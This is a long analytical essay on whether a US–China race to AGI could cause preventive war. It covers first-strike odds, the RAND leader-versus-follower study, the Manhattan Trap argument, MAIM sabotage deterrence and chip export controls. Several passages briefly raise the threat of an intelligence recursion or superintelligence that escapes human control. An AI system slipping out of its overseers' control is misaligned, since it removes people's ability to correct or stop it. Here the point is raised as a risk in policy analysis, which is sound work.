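Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by attempting a first strike and another 100 units to retaliation if the strike fails. With even odds of success, victory has to be worth at least 102 units to justify the attempt. At 90 per cent it has to be worth about 12, and at 99 per cent about 2. Better odds can therefore make a first strike much more tempting even when success is well short of certain.

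But the attacker has to trust the odds. Suppose an AI system estimates a 99 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 99 or 50 per cent. The average is 74.5 per cent, so victory has to be worth about 36 instead of 2 to justify the attack. Fearon's point that nobody can test a first strike therefore matters even if AI makes the attack much better.

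The formula treats retaliation as all or nothing, but a partly successful strike would reduce the damage. Strategists disagree about how much this matters. Many academics think losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so destroying most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile. A government that took the second view, and also thought superintelligence would decide the future of the world, might attack at odds that Fearon would expect to deter it.

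*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that this kind of deterrence would fail in a race to AGI. It assumes that the winner gains absolute domination in every field, which leaves the loser with no credible second strike. Fearon denies this, so the model can't settle the argument, but it does show how dangerous the race would be if he were wrong.

### What nuclear weapons do not protect

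Nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are high enough. The United States didn't threaten Russia with a nuclear strike for invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's independence wasn't worth that risk to Americans. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect a country with far better AI to win more proxy wars, even if every nuclear deterrent survives. If the United States lost the AI race, it might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, even while it remained safe from invasion.

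Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he suspects that AI will favour defenders once several countries have it, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory. Both sides might also hesitate to start a complicated operation if each feared that the other had secretly broken into its military networks.

A shift of this kind could be large enough to worry a government, but it gives only a modest reason for preventive war. Influence in the South China Sea matters much less to the United States than its own survival, but a war with China would do the same damage whichever was at stake.

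A rival's slow decline could be more serious. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leader that makes a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, until its rival has lost most of its power. According to the paper, the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry, but Russia might become economically obsolete, and smaller nuclear powers would be weaker still. This approach is risky for the leader because nobody knows in advance which demand the rival will fight over.

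### Uncertainty about superintelligence

Fearon complains that sensible discussion of policy is impossible if people may credit AI with any power that physics allows. He also doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is now a real danger. People who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

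This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that AI will never find a way around nuclear weapons. It is less effective against Fearon's specific arguments, most of which don't depend on guessing what AI might invent. An attacker would still lack information that the defender had hidden or left to chance, and still couldn't test the attack.

Uncertainty also affects the two sides differently. A leader planning to disarm its rival needs to be almost sure that the attack will work, but a suspicion that it might is enough to frighten the rival. Even if Fearon is right that a first strike would never be a sensible gamble, the rival might therefore still fear one.

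A government considering preventive war would have to weigh its fear of a rival's AI against the risk that an attack would start a nuclear war. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival's AI will one day make its nuclear weapons useless, and considers that outcome as bad as a nuclear war. Even if an attack on the AI programme were certain to remove the danger, it would make sense only if the risk of starting a nuclear war were below 10 per cent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

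They worry more that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Such a launch would be preemptive rather than preventive. Fearon largely shares this worry and thinks such a launch is more likely than a planned attack.

Efforts to protect a deterrent can add to that danger. A government might let more officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically if its leaders die. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch much more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that relying on AI for military decisions could raise the chance of a major war.

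Fearon's conclusion holds only if states keep their weapons well hidden and adapt in time, and if leaders regard the loss of even a few cities as unacceptable. The United States and China can probably meet these conditions for now, although China's arsenal of about 600 warheads leaves it a smaller margin. The opposite conclusion requires a lead that lasts long enough to produce working weapons, a rival that fails to respond, and a leader willing to risk their country's cities on an untested plan. A four-to-nine-month lead in AI models falls well short of that. Such a lead could still frighten a government that expected it to grow quickly and couldn't see how far its rival had progressed.

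## Who has the stronger reason to strike, the leader or the follower

Suppose one country is six months from building AGI and its rival is a year away. The rival may want to attack now because it fears what the leader will do with a monopoly on AGI. If the rival holds back, the leader may want to attack once it has AGI, because it expects to lose its monopoly six months later. Levy's definition of preventive war covers both attacks, and people who warn that AI could cause a preventive war don't always make clear which one they mean.

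A follower has a reason to attack if it expects to stay behind, while a leader has one if it expects the follower to catch up. These forecasts are nearly opposite. Both can be right only if a short monopoly is enough for the leader to do the follower lasting harm, though governments can also act on wrong forecasts.

### The RAND study

In a study for the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared the leader's and the follower's motives for striking. The study is titled *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (also published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*). They set aside the technical questions and asked how rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states.

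Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study's four variables: the character of the expected power shift, the effectiveness of the available ways to prevent it, their costs, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. Conflict here includes the case where the rival never attacks but makes excessive demands once it is stronger, which is the outcome Fearon's declining state fears.

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

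The low absolute estimate makes sense because a government would have to believe several things at once. In their account, leaders might gamble on an attack if they thought that AGI would shift power decisively and permanently, that the rival was committed to destroying their country, that force could stop this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war. If each belief had an even chance and was independent of the others, a government would hold all four about 6 per cent of the time. The beliefs probably aren't independent, since a leader who fears AGI may also exaggerate the rival's hostility. But a government that held the first three would still need a reason to think that attacking a nuclear-armed rival would not lead to general war.

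### Why a monopoly might tempt its owner more

One might expect the follower to have the stronger motive to strike, because it has more to lose. It might end up at the leader's mercy if it fails to prevent a monopoly, whereas a leader that loses its monopoly falls only to parity.

In the two-period model, the leader's motive can still be stronger, because AGI would give it a better means of attack as well as an advantage to protect. Suppose the follower has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 5 per cent chance once its rival has AGI. The leader has a 90 per cent chance while its AGI monopoly lasts and a 50 per cent chance afterwards. With total war costs of 0.2, the left side of the inequality is 0.75 for the follower and 1.1 for the leader, so only the leader is above the threshold for war. The leader's chance of winning would fall slightly less than the follower's, but its chance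 of winning now is much higher, and the inequality counts that chance double.

The leader would also know more about what it was fighting over, because a government that already had AGI could see what the technology did, while a follower would have to decide whether to start a war based on a forecast. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage governments from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

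Fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse the order:

| Assumption changed | Follower | Leader | Above the threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.1 | Leader |
| The follower's chance of winning now is 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.1 | Both |
| The leader's chance stays at 0.9 without its monopoly | 0.75 | 0.7 | Neither |
| Total war costs are 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | Neither |
| Ten periods follow the shift instead of one | 4.8 | 4.7 | Both |

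The follower's chance might be as high as 0.7 if the leader's project depended on a few data centres that the follower could destroy. The last row covers how long the effects of AGI would last. Each extra period adds the size of the fall to the total, and the follower's fall is larger (0.45 against 0.4), so its motive eventually becomes stronger than the leader's. Someone who thinks that the first state to get AGI will stay ahead for generations should therefore worry more about an attack by the follower.

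Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if national leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect fast change and lasting advantages for whoever gets there first. Clark takes this to mean that a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead. This reading fits the study's finding about monopolies, but a follower with the same beliefs would be at least as alarmed.

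The most doubtful number in the example is the leader's 0.9. It depends on a country being able to turn AGI into military power before its monopoly ends. Clark notes that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up. Slow spread would also weaken the leader's motive, because its monopoly might end before it had any new weapons. If the odds are even both now and later, the leader's figure drops from 1.1 to 0.3.

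### Why a follower might attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) worry mainly that the follower would strike. They criticise the proposal that the United States should race to superintelligence with a project like the Manhattan Project. Supporters of this proposal assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and apply them to China. If American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, and Chinese leaders knew it, they would have good reason to attack the project.

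Chinese leaders would have to strike before the United States finished building superintelligence, because if it brought a decisive advantage, China could no longer deter the United States afterwards. The risk of nuclear retaliation might not stop them. The United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so Chinese leaders might expect a cyberattack or a conventional strike to lead only to a limited war. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about how governments would act, because the players weren't risking their own cities.

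Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions, in which a state could race without a serious risk of war:

- **The rival hasn't realised what superintelligence would mean.** They reply that the United States would then have no reason to race, since the argument for racing assumes that its rivals are racing too.
- **The rival doesn't know how far the project has got.** They think this is unlikely because China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers.
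- **The rival thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself.** The race would then have to be dangerously close, with almost all AI resources going into building superintelligence and no margin left for safety.

The reply to the last exception is awkward for anyone who wants a long lead to allow time for safety testing, because a long lead might also provoke an attack.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. The United States gains little from racing if China can steal its research, but security good enough to prevent theft would deprive China of a peaceful way to keep up and give it more reason to use force. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

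This is a good argument against people who hold both assumptions, but it doesn't show that an attack is likely. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect that if AI improved gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Their answer to the first exception also seems hasty. The United States might race for commercial reasons, or because it wrongly believed China was racing, while Chinese leaders remained unworried.

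### Why a follower might prefer to copy

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that China might have no interest in stopping American progress. It could be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive work of working out how to build AGI, then taking the results and relying on its ability to put them to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then be self-defeating, because it would interrupt the research that Chinese spies were trying to collect. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether the American government could effectively control AGI built by a private company.

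In the model, copying improves the follower's prospects after the leader gets AGI. If it raised the follower's later chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.4, the follower's figure would fall from 0.75 to 0.4. Even if the follower had a 0.7 chance of winning now, its figure would be only 0.8, so it could still wait.

Copying the leader's AGI works only if the leader can't do anything decisive before the follower's copy is ready. Mueller assumes that AGI will not arrive before the 2030s and that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to adopt it widely. On that schedule, a follower that is nine months behind loses very little. If AGI instead let the leader build much better AI within weeks, the follower's copy might be far out of date by the time it was finished.

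A government with a monopoly on AGI has most to fear from a rival that can copy it quickly and cheaply. So although a strategy of copying gives China little reason to attack the United States, it may give the United States more reason to attack China.

### When losing the lead is dangerous

A leader whose rival catches up loses an advantage but doesn't become weak. If China caught up, the United States would still have its nuclear weapons, its allies and AI as good as China's. Fearon expects that if AI got much better at breaking into networks, it would also get much better at finding and fixing their vulnerabilities, so the net effect between two equally advanced states is unclear. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that armed forces at war adapt to each other, and that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a decisive victory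 over another great power. If this is right, being the first or only state with AGI is worth less than it appears.

Losing the lead could be dangerous if the follower went on to overtake the leader, though a follower that had caught up mainly by copying might be unable to do so.

The former leader might also have come to depend on its advantage. If the United States had counted on better AI to make up for having fewer ships near Taiwan, for example, parity in AI would leave it weaker there than before.

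Parity could also be unstable if AGI let whichever side moved first disarm the other. Two equal rivals would then each fear an attack at any moment, and the leader's last chance to strike without facing the same threat would be while it still had a monopoly on AGI. This is probably the strongest reason for a leader to attack. It requires the kind of disarming strike that Fearon thinks is close to impossible against a well-prepared nuclear power, although a government might still believe it could carry one out.

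Otherwise, the danger depends mostly on how hostile the leader thinks its rival is, as it did when the United States overtook Britain.

Rendall and colleagues also mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, even a successful attack might give the leader only a few more months of superiority before spies eroded its lead again.

### What a leader could do instead of attacking

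A leader that expects its rival to catch up can attack, race on, bargain or accept parity. The same model allows a rough comparison, using the leader's odds from before (0.9 now and 0.5 later) and a war that costs each side 0.1:

| The leader's choice | What the figure assumes | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The winner takes the prize in both periods | 1.7 |
| Bargain | The follower concedes as much as it credibly can | 1.6 |
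| Race on | An even chance of keeping the lead, and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys tomorrow's prize | 1.53 |
| Accept parity | Each side's share matches its chance of winning a war | 1.4 |

Attacking is slightly better for the leader, but only because the assumed harm from war is so small. If war reduced the leader's payoff by 0.5, attacking would be worth 1.3, which is less than accepting parity. The 0.9 chance of success also looks high for a war between the United States and China. Mazarr argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

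A leader can try to stay ahead by speeding up. This raises the risk of an accident, but a government may accept that risk if it fears its rival more. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. But if an agreement could bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent, the United States would be safer holding back.

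Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Many people instead regard it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

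That result depends heavily on the low payoff for winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, a government would have to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival's restraint. If it were worth more than 10, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because they think a state that wins may still lose control of its superintelligence or see its own democracy collapse. Someone who expects a safe and permanent advantage would set it much higher.

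A shrinking lead makes bargaining harder in another way. The leader can offer to share its technology or hold back its next system, but these offers lose value as the follower catches up. The follower therefore has a reason to stall the talks, and the leader may suspect it of stalling even when it isn't.

**Accepting parity.** A leader can also prepare to live without its lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say the United States should focus on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than on winning or slowing the race. They recommend a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise argues that national AI strategy should center on resilience and risk management.

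In the model, such preparation raises what the leader can expect after its monopoly ends. If its later chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.7, accepting parity would be worth 1.6 and the best bargain 1.8, which is better than attacking. Preparation would also be useful if the follower never caught up, whereas the benefit of an attack depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

### How American and Chinese officials see the race

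American officials talk about AI as a race that somebody will win. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Some company leaders use similar language. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

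It is less clear what officials think the winner would get. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In December of that year, Katzke and Futerman wrote that this idea had not yet had much influence on policy. They thought the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* also expressed doubt that a race to AGI had begun, despite the rhetoric.

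A belief that the first state to get AGI will keep its advantage can change what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The exercises suggest that a government with this belief might act with less deliberation than usual, though they don't show that real officials would attack anyone.

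Trump's confidence is reassuring in this respect, but it may hide private doubts, and it could disappear quickly if a Chinese company released the world's best model. American officials would then still believe that the winner takes everything, but they would no longer expect the United States to win.

The evidence on Chinese officials is more indirect. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This would fit a fast-follower strategy, but also a government that doubts superintelligence is coming. A fast follower would be watching for the moment to copy, but a government with such doubts might not have prepared for that moment at all.

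Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely enough that its fears will largely depend on whether American superintelligence would actually disempower it. But if Chinese sceptics are wrong about today's methods, China might spend the crucial years on other kinds of AI and have little time left to catch up by copying.

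## Whether an attack would restore the lead

A government that bombs its rival's largest data centre gains only as much time as the rival needs to replace it. The attack is worth making only if it delays the rival more than the rival's retaliation delays the attacker.

### What an attack could destroy

An AI programme needs chips, data centres to house them, electricity, skilled researchers and the models they have already trained. An attacker could target any of these. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks and covert sabotage, through the assassination of leading researchers, to missile strikes and nuclear weapons.

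Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think today's programmes are easy to disrupt. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Much of a programme would survive an attack, though. The researchers would still know how they had trained their last model. The model is a computer file, so its developer can keep copies in many places. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could rebuild its data centres or move training to other ones, and that training depends less and less on a single site. According to an article in Lawfare, new weapons spread quickly between countries even before the digital era, and AI is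 likely to spread faster still because digital technology is easy to copy.

Computing power is therefore the obvious target. A state that lost half its chips would still have its best model, but it could run fewer copies and would need longer to train the next one. This loss becomes more serious as AI does more of the research, because fewer chips then also mean fewer AIs doing research.

An attacker might slow a rival without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes. At the other extreme, Delaney thinks a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could set AI back by years by damaging the power grid and electronics across the country. The attacks that would gain the most time are also the most likely to bring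 a nuclear response.

### Counting the months

An attacker's expected lead after an attack equals its current lead, plus the delay it can expect to cause, minus the delay it can expect to suffer from retaliation.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of delaying the follower by 12 months. The expected delay is six months. Suppose there is also an 80 per cent chance that the follower retaliates and sets the leader back 10 months, an expected setback of eight months. The expected lead then falls to four months (6 + 6 − 8), so the leader would do better not to attack. If the chance of retaliation is only 20 per cent, the expected setback is two months and the expected lead rises to ten. If the chance is 60 per cent, the attack leaves the expected lead unchanged at six months.

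These averages hide how badly the attack could go. If its success and the retaliation don't depend on each other, there are four possible results:

| Attack works? | Rival retaliates? | Result for the leader | Chance if retaliation is likely (80%) | Chance if retaliation is unlikely (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 18 months ahead | 10% | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 8 months ahead | 40% | 10% |
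| No | No | 6 months ahead | 10% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 4 months behind | 40% | 10% |

When retaliation is likely, the leader has a 40 per cent chance of ending up behind the rival it attacked. The true figure might be lower, since a rival that suffered no damage might retaliate less severely.

A follower that is six months behind and has the same odds, with a 20 per cent chance of retaliation, will still be two months behind on average after attacking. It might attack anyway if it only wanted to stop the leader from doing something decisive in the meantime.

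The gain is also temporary. If the follower closes the gap by one month every three months, a six-month lead lasts 18 months and a ten-month lead lasts 30. An attack that extends the lead from six months to ten therefore gains the leader a year, after which the leader faces the same decision with a more hostile rival. This calculation leaves out the deaths, the economic damage and the risk of nuclear war.

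No government could estimate these numbers with much confidence. Even after the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, estimates of how long they had delayed it ranged from a few months to two years.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. In 2025 they proposed this form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as part of a strategy that also calls for limiting the spread of advanced chips and staying competitive in AI.

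"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from the premise that a state with sole access to superintelligence could dominate all the others. That state's rivals would not believe a promise to use this power peacefully. Russia, for example, would doubt American assurances. The most likely route to such dominance is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would give even the leader's allies a reason to object.

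The last premise is that states can sabotage each other's projects. If all the premises hold, a state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance will try to disable the rival's project, and a state that expects this response may decide not to make the bid.

The proposed response escalates from espionage and covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Each step is meant to warn the rival that worse will follow. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should discuss which projects they would find intolerable, let each other verify what they are doing, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that it looks like preparation for a breakout.

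The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets this logic backwards. Cold War nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which removed the reason to strike first, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. A government that sees ambiguous evidence can wait under MAD, because its submarines will still be able to retaliate later, but under MAIM it may lose its only chance to act by waiting.

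Wildeford and Delaney compare the two in more detail. Several of their points concern how reliably each kind of threat would work:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | A nuclear attack | AI progress, with no agreed limit |
| Would the other side see it? | Yes, in time to react | Perhaps not, if the developer hides its work |
| Is it clear who attacked? | Yes | Often not |
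| Would the response work? | Almost certainly | Uncertain, because the target may recover |
| Do both sides understand the arrangement? | Yes | Not yet |

### Would the threat be believed?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers a successful attack. If an attack would succeed 70 per cent of the time, a state that carries on still has up to a 30 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence, while one that stops has none. The threat therefore gives a state a reason to stop only if the attack would do further harm, or if stopping would bring something in return, such as a matching halt by the rival.

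They also warn that a fast enough rival could reach superintelligence before anyone attacked, then use it to block an attack. This possibility would give states a reason to hide their progress and hurry, and give their rivals a reason to attack early.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the attacker would dare to strike. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. The United States could make that choice more likely by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its research progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits. *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that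 states will act if a rival races ahead, but questions whether sabotage could stop progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They agree that MAD rests on retaliation and MAIM on striking first, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. (They call it preemption, although in Levy's terms it is mostly prevention.) They argue that because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, it doesn't matter much whether the victim can tell who attacked. They also say MAIM doesn't have to last as long as nuclear deterrence has, and they hope it will hold for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement.

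The comparison with Iran is accurate but not very encouraging for a state considering an attack. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and its attackers still attacked again eight months later. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so attacking either would be more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of attack would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state from racing. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. It might also choose a less alarming way of developing AI than a full recursion. If it fortified its programme, refused inspections and ignored minor sabotage, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile.

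The first two parts of this answer are sensible, and the sum should include the delay that protection causes. The third part is weaker, because a state may fortify its data centres either to dominate or because somebody has threatened to bomb them. Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure for purely defensive reasons, and Frelinger and Mueller also want an AI industry that could withstand an attack. If both countries took this advice, neither could delay the other by much. If the attack in the earlier sum had a 10 per cent chance of success and retaliation caused a delay of only two months, the lead would fall only from 6 months to 5.6, even with an 80 per cent chance of retaliation. Such protection might make both countries feel safer, but it would also remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

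Hendrycks and Khoja think many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about the race to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even without a doctrine. They suggest that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing a rival's models. In their view, MAIM gives states a less drastic option to try first. They may be right that the temptation exists anyway, but a public doctrine could still make it worse by leading each side to expect an attack.

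They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They argue that a bid for total dominance deserves that description more, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. The self-defence argument depends on whether the project really could bring dominance, which Fearon doubts, and on whether the attacker could tell. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, for now, most people regard training an AI model as a normal activity and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous.

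Some of the disagreement is about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks one could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts range from months to years. A longer recursion gives a rival more time to sabotage the project, but also more time to copy it, and a rival that can copy it has less need to attack.

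Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works roughly as described, and a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. They are one person's judgement, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still expect it to go wrong fairly often.

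### Export controls as prevention without force

A government can also delay a rival by refusing to sell it what it needs. Such export controls fall short of preventive war in Levy's sense, but they may compare well with an attack. If they were certain to delay the follower by three months and provoked no retaliation, they would raise a six-month lead to nine months. The attack with a 20 per cent chance of retaliation raised it to ten months, but at the risk of a war.

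The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the strictness of the controls has varied. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for such chips worldwide, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further by replacing the presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review.

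Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, because the controls covered shipments but not remote use. In November 2026 the American government tried to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

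According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller has needed a licence since 19 November if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips, and operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked data centres. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The new rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

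Several of these countries are on the list because American officials think chips sold there may end up in China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### How much the controls slow China

The first reports suggest the new rule could cause a substantial delay. Moonshot AI rents much of its computing power abroad. The company expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

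In the earlier example, with a release every six months, the measured lag rose from four months to ten between releases and averaged seven. With 12 months between releases, it would rise from four months to 16 and average ten, three months more. The average would be higher still if each new model also arrived further behind.

Other companies are also late. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's Kimi K4 may slip to the middle of 2027. The chip rule can't explain all of this, because GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when the rule was about a week old. Z.ai still hoped at that point to finish the model by the end of the year, so the rule may account for only the last few months of the delay.

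American AI companies are also cracking down on the distillation of their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as hurt by both this crackdown and the chip controls, so it is hard to tell how much harm each does. The forecasts come from unnamed people close to those developers, who may want to make the controls look either cruel or ineffective.

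Ahmed warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, which is only slightly more than the eight months that CAISI estimated in April. After four years of controls, Chinese developers are still within a year of the best American models. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller or gone altogether, so this doesn't prove that they have failed. Renting and smuggling have also weakened the controls, so nobody has yet seen what strict ones would do.

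The effect may fade as China makes more of its own chips. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that most Chinese models are designed for Nvidia chips, but that developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which makes GLM, are adapting new models to Chinese ones. It argues that cutting China off will speed this up. The raid on Osirak may also have sped up Iraq's nuclear programme. Chinese companies would have some reason to develop their own chips even if Nvidia could sell freely, but they would have fewer guaranteed customers.

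The history of the controls also suggests that American officials saw the AI lead as one interest among several and were willing to give up some of it for a trade truce. In January the government made it easier to sell H200s to China, which it would hardly have done if it were convinced that its window was closing. Tang reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

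### China's own window, and Taiwan

Controls that protect an American lead could give China a reason to act before they take full effect, as the oil embargo gave Japan in 1941. But unlike oil, chips aren't consumed when they're used. A Chinese company that can't buy new chips can keep training models on its old ones for years, although it will fall behind competitors with better hardware. Chinese leaders therefore face a gap that may widen, but no date on which their AI industry will stop. Growing domestic production gives them another reason to wait.

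The mid-February deadline is closer to the Japanese case, since some companies could lose much of their computing power at once. But only a few companies would be affected, and the Chinese government could give them priority for domestic chips or bargain for licences.

Taiwan makes the problem more dangerous. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war there would probably stop production, even if neither side meant to destroy the factories.

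Such a stoppage would hurt both countries, but the American controls reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan because they already cut it off from Taiwanese chips. Suppose that without controls, the stoppage would delay American and Chinese AI by 12 months each, leaving a six-month American lead unchanged. If controls had already forced China to rely mostly on its own chips, the stoppage might delay China by only four months, and China would end up two months ahead (6 + 4 − 12).

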